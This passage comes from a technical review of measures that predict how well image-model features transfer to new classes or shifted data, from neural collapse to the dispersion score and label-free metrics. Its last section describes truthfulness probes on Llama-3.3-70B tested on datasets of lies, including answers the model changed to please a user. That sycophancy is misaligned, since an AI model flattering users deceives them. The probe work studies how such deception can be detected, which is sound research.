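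Any separation measured on held-out data should correlate somewhat with accuracy. That doesn't explain why the correlation was weaker when Li and colleagues measured the trace ratio on the target dataset, where they also measured accuracy, than when they measured it on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 value may partly reflect how good a network's features are in general.

They also report the correlation for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They compared results for this one network across several datasets, so the correlation mainly shows that the trace ratio is higher on datasets where CLIP performs worse, and it cannot help anyone choose between networks.

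Li and colleagues go on to conjecture that fine-tuning works best when it makes the features of the target training data as collapsed as possible. Their own results with a ResNet-50 support this on one dataset and contradict it on another:

| What trains on the target data | Aircraft: trace ratio | Aircraft: accuracy | Pets: trace ratio | Pets: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear probe only | 19.84 | 44.8% | 1.49 | 90.9% |
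| One inner layer and the classifier | 2.71 | 72.0% | 0.56 | 92.0% |
| The same, with a shortcut from that layer to the classifier | 1.23 | 72.6% | 0.39 | 92.1% |
| The whole network | 0.25 | 83.5% | 0.12 | 86.3% |

On the pets dataset, training the whole network gave the most collapsed features and the lowest accuracy. Once the features have been trained on the target images, the trace ratio on those images measures class separation on training data, and a network can lower the ratio by memorising the images.

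The relation between transfer and collapse on the source classes depended on the degree of collapse. Among the ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-100, a higher source trace ratio went with better transfer to CIFAR-10, but only up to a value of about 1. In another experiment the trend continued beyond 2. Li and colleagues suggest that the trace ratio mixes two effects, since it rises both when classes keep more internal variety, which helps transfer, and when class means move closer together, which hurts it. An untrained network, for instance, has a very high trace ratio and poor features. Because the turning point differs between experiments, an engineer with only the source data can't tell which side of it a network is on.

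### Six networks and five unseen classes

A direct test is to measure the separation of source and target classes in the same networks. In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) took six networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on 15 classes of CIFAR-100. The target classes were five kinds of flower that they found in CIFAR-100 but not in ImageNet.

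To measure separation, they grouped the features into as many clusters as there were classes, without using the labels. They then scored how well the clusters matched the true classes, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. They did this at many layers and kept the best score. They also trained linear probes on 500 images of the flowers and tested them on 360 others:

| Network | Accuracy, source classes | Cluster score, source classes | Cluster score, flowers | Probe accuracy, flowers |
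|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 97% | 0.84 | 0.26 | 90% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 0.79 | 0.15 | 80% |
| CvT | 95% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 80% |
| Pyramid ViT | 92% | 0.76 | 0.21 | 82% |
| PoolFormer | 93% | 0.75 | 0.22 | 83% |
| Swin | 95% | 0.71 | 0.04 | 67% |

The source score correctly identifies the best and worst networks for flowers, but it ranks the other four in the reverse of the correct order, apart from one tie. Source accuracy is no better a guide, since Swin matches ConvNeXt V2 and CvT on the source classes but is 13 points worse on flowers. The sample is small, with six networks and one set of flowers.

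The cluster score also understates what the features contain. Swin's clusters barely matched the kinds of flower, with a score of 0.04, but a linear probe still reached 67% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. On a second dataset, whose classes were Chinese calligraphers, cluster scores for unseen calligraphers ranged from 0.50 to 0.78, while probe accuracies were all between 93% and 97%.

The best layer for unseen classes depended on the architecture but was usually the same on both datasets. It was early in ViT, in the middle of Pyramid ViT and PoolFormer, and at the very end of Swin. During fine-tuning, the separation of the source classes tended to improve with accuracy, but that of the unseen classes often levelled off, and in most networks it fell at least once.

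### Similarity between old and new classes

These results leave open why a network separates some new classes and not others. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, analysed a two-layer network after a single step of gradient descent. They assume that the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of features are all large and of similar size. The trained features are then mostly a sum of two parts. One comes from the random initial weights. The other depends on how far an input lies along certain directions that training picked out. With two source classes of equal size, there is one such direction,

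$$\beta=\tfrac12\left(\bar x_1-\bar x_2\right),$$

where $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the average inputs of the two classes. For a new class with average input $\mu$, the sign of $\beta^\top\mu$ shows which source class it resembles more, and the size shows how strongly.

Suppose the network has learned to tell cats from trucks. Dogs resemble cats and buses resemble trucks, so $\beta^\top\mu$ has opposite signs for dogs and buses, and the features separate them well. Dogs and foxes both fall on the cat side, and the more strongly they resemble cats, the more alike their features become. For inputs unrelated to either source class, $\beta^\top\mu$ is close to zero, and only the random initial features can distinguish them.

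Yoo and colleagues derived formulas for these effects but established the trends by evaluating the formulas numerically. They also report that a new class is more "cohesive" the more it resembles the source classes. They define cohesion as the squared length of the class's mean feature vector, averaged over random initial weights. This does not directly measure how widely the class scatters around that mean.

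Their experiments with ResNets and real photographs mostly agree with the analysis. They trained on cars, birds, household products or clothes, and checked how often a test image's nearest neighbour in feature space belonged to the same unseen class. Training on the matching domain gave the best result in 29 of 32 cases. Adding all the ImageNet classes to the training data had no clear advantage over adding only the related ones.

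They also tested the prediction about dogs and foxes. Removing unseen classes that the network assigned to the same source class raised the nearest-neighbour score by 2.31 percentage points more, on average, than removing the same number at random. Individual results ranged from 12.71 points better to 6.04 points worse. This suggests one reason more source classes helped in Galanti and colleagues' experiments, since two new classes are less likely to resemble the same source class when there are 60 of them instead of five.

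### Structure inside collapsed classes

Two classes can remain distinguishable after training even if they shared a label. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it showed neural collapse. If the collapse had been complete, no classifier using the network's representations could have exceeded 50% accuracy on the ten original classes.

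Yang and colleagues split each of the five groups into two clusters without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting clusters. After they matched clusters to classes, the classifier was more than 93% accurate on the ten original classes, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

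For example, suppose two merged groups have means 2 apart. Within each group, the means of the two original classes are 0.02 apart, and each original class has a standard deviation of 0.001. The CDNV of the merged groups is about 0.000025, which is nearly perfect collapse. The CDNV of the two original classes inside a group is 0.0025, so the nearest-mean bound limits the error between them to 1%. They can still be told apart because the distance between their means, though only a hundredth of the distance between the groups, is 20 times their standard deviation.

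A low source trace ratio therefore doesn't prove that the features have lost the information a target task needs. Hui and colleagues found that more collapse made merged classes harder to recover. The two results are compatible because a network can lose some of the information that separates the merged classes without losing all of it.

How well a network separates the original classes within a merged class depends on the classes and the network. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which group similar things together, the features mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. Classes grouped at random stayed much better separated. The analysis by Yoo and colleagues also predicts that similar classes are hard to separate when they share a label. ResNet and DenseNet kept the original CIFAR-10 classes apart inside the merged ones, but VGG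 did not. The learning rate and weight decay also affected how clear the structure was.

### Effective dimension and utility

If transfer depends on the variation that remains within source classes, the shape of that variation might predict transfer better than its total amount. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, using measures from a theory of how easily a linear classifier separates clouds of points.

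The theory starts from a thought experiment. Take the features of each class as a cloud and project all the clouds onto a random subspace. If the subspace has many dimensions, a linear classifier can still separate them, but if it has few, they run into each other. The critical number $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions at which separation still succeeds at least half the time. For $P$ classes,

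$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\left(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\right)}.$$

- **Effective dimension**, $D_{\text{eff}}$, is roughly the number of directions in which a class varies. It gives most weight to the points that matter for drawing a boundary.
- **Effective radius**, $R_{\text{eff}}$, is the size of that variation relative to the class centre.
- **Effective utility**, $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, runs from 0 to 1. It is low when a network has squeezed its classes more than it needed to in order to separate them.

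Collapse lowers utility in this formula because, beyond some point, shrinking the classes further doesn't make them easier to separate. At least one dimension is always necessary, so $N_{\text{crit}}$ can't fall below 1, and utility can be at most $P D_{\text{eff}}/(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})$. With two classes and an effective dimension of 10, this limit is 0.20 at a radius of 0.1 and 0.002 at a radius of 0.01.

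A low effective dimension makes the source classes easier to separate. But Chou and colleagues expected it to be associated with poor transfer, because a network whose classes vary in few directions may rely on few features. For example, it might recognise cows partly by the grass around them.

They trained residual networks, VGGs and three other convolutional designs on CIFAR-10, with 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, two optimisers and three random seeds. Training accuracy was above 99% for every network, and test accuracy was between 88% and 95%. The networks differed much more in transfer than these accuracies suggested, as measured by linear probes on CIFAR-100 and, for some networks, on a subset of ImageNet.

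Across architectures and optimisers, networks with higher effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 transferred better. A simpler measure, the participation ratio, also predicted transfer well. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the variances of a class along its principal directions, the ratio is $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$. Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 9 and 1 give 1.2. The trace ratio predicted transfer less well or less consistently than these measures, and CIFAR-10 accuracy was also a weak predictor. Effective dimension and utility predicted transfer about as well when computed on the training images as on test images, so the engineer would need no extra data.

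The correlations come from sweeps over learning rate and weight decay, and Chou and colleagues did not control for either. They restrict their claim to networks that have learned the source task about equally well, because an untrained network has a very high effective dimension and transfers badly. Li and colleagues met the same difficulty with the trace ratio.

### Choosing between published ImageNet networks

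Chou and colleagues then tested whether their measures could help engineers choose between sets of pretrained weights. The PyTorch software library offers 20 architectures with two sets of ImageNet weights each, v1 and v2, and v2 has the higher ImageNet accuracy. For each architecture, they recommended the set with the higher effective dimension and utility on ImageNet validation images. They made no recommendation if the two measures favoured different sets or if a difference was within the estimation error. They then used linear probes on nine other datasets to determine which set transferred better.

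The rule made a recommendation for 14 architectures and was right in 92 of the resulting 126 comparisons, or 73%. Some examples, with v1 before v2:

| Architecture | Effective dimension | Effective utility | ImageNet accuracy | Rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet Y (800MF) | 11.27, 9.42 | 0.937, 0.913 | 76.4%, 78.8% | 8 of 9 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.48, 9.14 | 0.920, 0.910 | 78.3%, 82.3% | 7 of 9 |
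| Wide ResNet-50 | 9.19, 10.59 | 0.914, 0.925 | 78.5%, 81.6% | 8 of 9 |
| ViT-B | 9.56, 8.86 | 0.956, 0.928 | 81.9%, 85.3% | 7 of 9 |
| ViT-L | 9.56, 6.49 | 0.947, 0.888 | 85.2%, 88.1% | 4 of 9 |
| ViT-H | 9.89, 8.32 | 0.946, 0.907 | 85.7%, 88.6% | 1 of 9 |

Across all 20 architectures, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37% of cases. On the 14 for which the rule made a recommendation, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right in 40 of 126 comparisons, or 32%. The differences in probe accuracy could be large. For example, the 800MF RegNet's probe accuracy on aircraft was 42.3% with v1 and 30.1% with v2, although v2 was better on ImageNet.

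However, always choosing v1 would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%, which is nearly as good as the measures' 73%. The measures favoured v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures, and the entire difference comes from the other one, Wide ResNet-50. The test shows that the v2 training recipes often compressed the source classes and harmed transfer. This fits the findings of Kornblith and colleagues, since label smoothing is among the recipe changes that Chou and colleagues list. The test is weaker evidence that the measures could rank networks trained with unrelated recipes.

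The rule failed on the larger vision transformers. It was right in 80 of 99 comparisons for convolutional networks but in only 12 of 27 for transformers. ViT-L's effective dimension fell more than any other architecture's, yet its v2 weights did better on five of the nine datasets and raised probe accuracy on aircraft from 45.5% to 55.8%. For the transformers, v1 training only fitted a linear classifier to ImageNet on top of features from earlier pretraining, while v2 continued training the whole network. Features can evidently become both more compressed and more useful when the network learns something new from the extra training.

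Other measures of the source classes, including the trace ratio and the participation ratio, did about as well as effective dimension and utility. Alone or in pairs, these other measures had success rates of 62% to 76%. So the advantage that Chou and colleagues' measures had on CIFAR-10 did not clearly carry over to these networks.

The choice between v1 and v2 matters less if the engineer retrains the whole network on the target task, as was also true of the training objectives Kornblith and colleagues studied. On flowers and cars, v1 and v2 reached similar final accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at first.

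### Measures that need no labels

An engineer may have many images from the target task but no labels for them. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) tests measures for this situation on 260 vision models. It compares each measure, computed from the features of the target images alone, with the accuracy of a linear classifier on the same dataset.

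The most reliable was intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed locally. For each of $N$ images, let $\rho_i$ be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. The estimate is

$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_i\log\rho_i}.$$

In a space with many dimensions, the two distances are almost equal, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is high. If the logarithms average 0.1, the estimate is 10.

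The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with accuracy for this and two other measures. RankMe estimates how many directions the features use overall. Self-Cluster measures how much the features bunch together, from 0 for an even spread over a sphere to 1 for a single point. An asterisk marks values that are not statistically significant.

| Measure | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food | Flowers | Places | Satellite images |
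|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.60 | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.76 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| RankMe | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.09* | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Self-Cluster | −0.18* | −0.09* | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.27 | 0.09* |

Arputharaj and colleagues found that models with lower intrinsic dimension were more accurate on every dataset, while Chou and colleagues found that models with *higher* effective dimension transferred better. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Chou and colleagues measured single source classes, whereas Arputharaj and colleagues measured all the target images together. A good model for a target task may well place that task's images in a compact, orderly way while still allowing plenty of variation within the classes it originally trained on. The measures also differ, since intrinsic dimension depends only on each point's closest neighbours.

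The correlations vary too much between datasets for intrinsic dimension to replace a test on labelled data. It is fairly informative for flowers but nearly useless for scenes and satellite images. The ImageNet correlation is also hard to interpret, because most of the models had trained on ImageNet. Arputharaj and colleagues add that the reliability of every measure depends on the model's architecture and training.

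How well a measure predicts transfer also depends on the classifier used. The condition number, which compares the largest and smallest spread of the features, had a correlation of 0.55 with the linear classifier's accuracy on satellite images. Arputharaj and colleagues attribute most of its apparent success to the way they fitted that classifier, since most of its correlations disappeared when they classified each image by its nearest neighbour instead. With the same change of classifier, Self-Cluster's correlation on CIFAR-100 strengthened from an insignificant −0.18 to −0.53.

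## Predicting accuracy on the same classes when the data change

A network can lose accuracy on familiar classes because its inputs change, for instance when a camera lens gets dirty or a hospital buys a new scanner. The engineer then has plenty of new inputs but no labels for them, and wants to know how accurate the network still is. Class separation on the training data stays the same whatever the new inputs look like, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from how well the features of the new inputs separate.

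### The dispersion score

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, proposed a measure that needs neither labels nor training data. They call it the dispersion score and compute it in three steps:

1. Run the network on the new inputs and group them by predicted class.
2. Compute the mean feature vector $\tilde\mu_j$ of each group and the mean $\bar\mu$ of all the features.
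3. Weight each group's squared distance from $\bar\mu$ by the number of inputs in the group, $m_j$, and combine the $k$ groups:

$$S=\log\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}m_j\lVert\tilde\mu_j-\bar\mu\rVert^2}{k-1}$$

Suppose a network has a single feature, which is 4 for each of four cats and −4 for each of four trucks. The sum is 8 × 16 = 128, so the score is 4.85. If fog changes the feature to 1 for the cats and −1 for the trucks, the sum falls to 8 and the score to 2.08.

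To turn the score into an estimate of accuracy, the engineer fits a straight line between score and error on shifted datasets that have labels, then uses the line to predict the error on the new data.

Xie and colleagues trained three residual networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They tested them on standard corrupted copies of the test images, known as CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C. The two CIFAR collections apply 19 corruptions, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each, which makes 95 datasets. TinyImageNet-C has 15 corruptions and 75 datasets. The table gives the R² of the linear fit between each measure and the true error, averaged over the three networks:

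| Measure | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C | Seconds per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion score | 0.972 | 0.962 | 0.970 | 10–11 |
| ProjNorm | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.972 | 326–350 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.926 | 0.946 | 0.693 | not reported |
| Fréchet distance | 0.874 | 0.864 | 0.847 | not reported |

ProjNorm retrains the network on the new inputs and measures how much its weights change. It did better on CIFAR-100-C and slightly better on TinyImageNet-C, but took about 30 times as long. Thresholded confidence picks a confidence level so that the share of ordinary validation examples above it matches the network's accuracy on those examples, then counts how many new inputs are above it.

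The Fréchet distance measures how far the new features as a whole have moved from the training features, but a large move need not affect the predictions. A ResNet-50 was 61% accurate on one corrupted dataset and 47% on another, though the two were almost the same distance from the training data (223.4 and 224.0).

The dispersion score also worked with as few as 50 images, and on test sets with very unequal class sizes. In the second case it depends on the weights $m_j$. Without them, R² for ResNet-50 on an imbalanced CIFAR-100-C fell from 0.956 to 0.395. But the weights also make the score vary with dataset size. Doubling the number of inputs adds log 2, or about 0.69, even if the features are distributed identically, so scores are only comparable between datasets of equal size.

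### Distance between groups and tightness within them

Unlike most measures of class separation, the dispersion score ignores the spread within groups. Xie and colleagues tested this spread separately, measuring it as the squared distance from each feature vector to the mean of its predicted group. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, the spread had almost no relation to the error. Dividing by it, as the usual ratios do, would therefore have added mostly noise.

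Two effects could explain this. A corruption that pulls all the features towards the overall mean makes the groups tighter as well as closer together. Grouping by prediction also hides some of the spread, because an image that drifts far enough from its own class joins another group and no longer adds to the spread of its original group.

The finding fits poorly with the theory that Xie and colleagues offer for their score. For two classes with probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$, they cite the bound

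$$\text{lowest achievable error}\;\le\;\frac{2P_1P_2}{1+P_1P_2\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is a distance between the classes. With equally common classes, the limit is 25% at $\Delta=4$ and 12.5% at $\Delta=12$. But $\Delta$ stands for measures such as the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses the distance between classes relative to their spread, while the score uses the distance alone. The bound also concerns true classes and the best possible classifier, whereas the score uses the predictions of one particular network. The support for the score is therefore the measured correlation.

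### Groups built from the network's own predictions

The score can stay the same when the network makes confident errors. Suppose a change in the data moves one of the four cats to −4 and one of the four trucks to 4. Accuracy drops to 75%, but the network still predicts four cats at 4 and four trucks at −4, so the score is still 4.85. If the score were computed with the true labels, the class means would be 2 and −2 and the score would fall to 3.47.

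This problem hardly mattered on corrupted images. When Xie and colleagues replaced the predicted labels with the true ones, the average R² was 0.970, 0.950 and 0.956 on the three collections, slightly lower than with the predicted labels. They suggest that the network still extracts enough information from most corrupted images to keep each class together. If so, corruption mainly moves the classes closer to each other, which the score can detect.

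The dispersion score failed on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. Xie and colleagues fitted the line on CIFAR-10-C and used it to predict accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The score had a mean squared error of 1.359, the worst of the methods they compared, while ProjNorm had 0.847. A version of the score with normalised features and true labels had an error of 0.483. The attacks moved images into the wrong groups and pushed the groups further apart, so the features looked better separated as accuracy fell.

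Confident errors also occur without an attacker. For example, a network trained on photographs in which most blond people are women may confidently classify blond men as not blond. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that accuracy estimates based only on the network under test become unreliable under distribution shift, because that network's predictions are biased. Its method therefore also uses a second, broadly trained model, which can expose errors that the two models don't share.

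### One network on many datasets, or many networks on one

The R² of 0.97 measures how well the score ranks corrupted datasets for one network. An engineer choosing a model needs to rank several networks on one dataset, and a score that works for the first task may not work for the second. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) treats the two tasks separately.

One reason is that stronger corruption changes almost everything about a network's behaviour. Even the network's average confidence had an R² of 0.916 on CIFAR-10-C. Another reason is that the dispersion score depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature adds log 4, or 1.39, to the score. This doesn't matter for a single network, whose scale is fixed, but it can distort a comparison between architectures.

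Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten label-free measures on the second task, using 1,444 networks and 29 shifted datasets. The table compares Spearman's rank correlations between the dispersion score and accuracy in the two kinds of test:

| Images | One network, many corrupted datasets | Many networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.990 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.988 | 0.718 |
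| TinyImageNet-C | 0.987 | 0.274 |

The last row somewhat overstates the contrast, because Yu and colleagues used networks trained on the full ImageNet and only the strongest corruptions. Still, a score that ranks corruptions almost perfectly for one network can be poor at predicting which network handles them best. An engineer choosing between networks will usually already know their ordinary test accuracy, so a separation score is useful here only if it adds information beyond that accuracy.

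### Natural changes in the data

Researchers can create blur and noise at will, but the changes that networks meet in use are more varied. Yu and colleagues call a measure effective if its rank correlation with accuracy exceeds 0.7. The dispersion score passed on 7 of the 29 datasets, and its median correlation was 0.53. Some examples, with two rival measures:

| Dataset | What changed | Dispersion score | Thresholded confidence | Agreement between networks |
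|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | backgrounds | 0.802 | 0.970 | 0.932 |
| ImageNet-V2 | newly collected photographs | 0.323 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-R | art, cartoons and toys | 0.232 | 0.742 | 0.926 |
| Camelyon17 | tissue slides from other hospitals | 0.747 | 0.296 | −0.637 |
| CheXpert | chest X-rays of ill women only | 0.782 | 0.052 | −0.530 |
| CivilComments | demographics, in online comments | −0.850 | 0.806 | 0.818 |

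On CivilComments, the networks whose predicted groups lay farthest apart tended to be the least accurate. None of the ten measures worked on every dataset, and the dispersion score did better than the other two measures in the table on Camelyon17 and CheXpert.

The CheXpert result is weaker evidence for class separation than it looks. All the test patients are ill, so there is only one true class and nothing to separate. If a network predicts "ill" for a share $p$ of $m$ images, and its two predicted groups lie a distance $D$ apart, the sum in the dispersion score equals $m\,p(1-p)D^2$. Since $p$ is also the accuracy, the score rises with accuracy below 50% simply because the groups become more equal in size. The 30 networks also covered only six combinations of architecture and pretraining, each trained with five random seeds.

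Tests of single networks on natural changes gave inconsistent results. In 2023, Xie and colleagues reported average R² values of 0.855 on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and 0.853 on Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four styles. In *MANO* (2024), Xie, Odonnat and colleagues reported values for the same score of 0.338 on PACS, 0.431 on Office-Home and 0.069 on DomainNet, a larger collection.

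For ResNet-50 on PACS, the R² was 0.827 in the 2023 paper and 0.073 in the 2024 paper. The two papers give nearly identical values for most of the other methods, so they probably used the same networks. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the 2023 test normalised the features and the 2024 test did not. If so, an engineer could hardly trust the score, because its R² depends so much on one processing step. PACS also has only four styles, so each R² is based on far fewer datasets than the results for corrupted images.

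### From features to predictions

Several later measures use the network's class scores or probabilities instead of its features. The measure in *MANO* is high when the network strongly favours a few classes for each input. It converts scores to probabilities differently when the network is uncertain. Its average R² was 0.891 on PACS, 0.854 on Office-Home and 0.899 on DomainNet.

Deng and colleagues favour the nuclear norm, which is high when predictions are confident and spread across the classes. They put the predicted probabilities in a matrix with one row per input and one column per class, add up its singular values (the strengths of its independent patterns), and divide by the largest possible total. With four inputs and two classes, the result is 1 if the network confidently assigns two inputs to each class, 0.71 if it confidently assigns all four to the same class, and 0.5 if it assigns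 each class a probability of 50% for every input. Confident predictions that are all wrong also score 1 if they are evenly spread, so this measure, like the dispersion score, can be high when accuracy is low.

In their tests, the nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.984 for single networks across datasets, and an average rank correlation of 0.883 for many networks on one dataset. The rank correlation depends heavily on which networks are compared. On ImageNet-V2 it was 0.939 in their collection of networks but 0.260 in Yu and colleagues' collection. The measure also became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many examples as the most common one.

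How well newer methods predict accuracy still depends on the kind of change in the data. *ALSA* (2025) estimates accuracy from the arrangement of the class scores. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set, one version of it was off by 0.61 percentage points on average, while a method that compares predicted and expected class frequencies was off by 6.20. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-100-C, the ALSA version was off by 7.26 points and the other method by 2.41.

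Separation in the features can also mislead after a network has adapted to new data. *COSMO* (2026) examined networks trained on artistic images in Office-Home and then adapted to unlabelled clip art. Before adaptation, accuracy was 43.6% and an index of class separation was 1.60. One adaptation method raised the index to 4.02 and accuracy to 69.9%. Another raised the index only to 3.34 but accuracy to 72.8%. The index correctly indicated that adaptation had helped, but it ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

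### Cosine distance to the original class means

When labelled data from the original source are available, an engineer can compare new inputs with the original class means instead of forming new groups. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, do this to choose a pretrained network and a source dataset before adaptation starts. For each unlabelled input, they compute the cosine distance to every source class mean. If $d_1$ is the smallest distance and $d_2$ the second smallest, the input's score is

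$$\frac{d_2-d_1}{d_2},$$

and they average this over all inputs. Distances of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.75, while 0.4 and 0.5 give 0.2. Dividing by $d_2$ also helps with the shared offset that inflates raw cosines, since distances of 0.02 and 0.08 give 0.75 as well.

Diniz and colleagues report that the score correlates strongly with accuracy after adaptation on four collections of images. Unlike most distances between datasets, the score can depend on the direction of transfer, which is useful because adapting from easy images to hard ones is harder than the reverse. But it is computed as if the nearest class were the correct one, so an input very close to the wrong class mean raises the score.

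### Cosine between probe directions

Researchers have used cosines to study why a linear probe on a language model works in one domain and fails in another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B. The two classes stayed the same while the domain varied among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Other datasets contained lies, including answers the model had changed to please a user.

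The study measured performance by the AUROC, which here is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Every probe scored above 0.95 in its own domain, so separation there couldn't show which probes would work elsewhere. A probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts, while one trained on answers that flattered the user reached only 0.60 on definitions.

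To explain these differences, the study compared the weight vector $w_A$ of a probe from one domain with the weight vector $w_B$ of a probe from the test domain. The plain cosine between them was near zero for most pairs, whether or not the probe transferred. The study therefore weighted the cosine by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma w_B}}$$

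A linear fit to the AUROC in the new domain had an R² of 0.98 using the weighted cosine and 0.56 using the plain cosine. The two measures differed less in ranking, with squared Spearman correlations of 0.95 and 0.75.

The weighting matters because the activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect its output, yet they count fully in the plain cosine. Suppose the data have variance 1 in one dimension and 0.0001 in another, and two probes have the weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). The probes rank nearly all examples in the same order, and their weighted cosine is 0.98, but their plain cosine is −0.98, close to the value of −1 for exact opposites.

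The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. If a probe from the test domain separates the classes well, another probe with almost the same outputs must also separate them well. This makes the close fit less surprising, although the study does not give a full theoretical explanation. In simulations with five kinds of data distribution, the weighted cosine's R² was at least 0.957, while the plain cosine's was at most 0.553.

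Estimating $\Sigma$ for this measure requires only unlabelled examples from the new domain, but training the second probe requires labelled ones, which an engineer could use to test the first probe directly. The weighted cosine therefore can't replace a labelled test in the new domain, though it helps to explain why a probe transfers.
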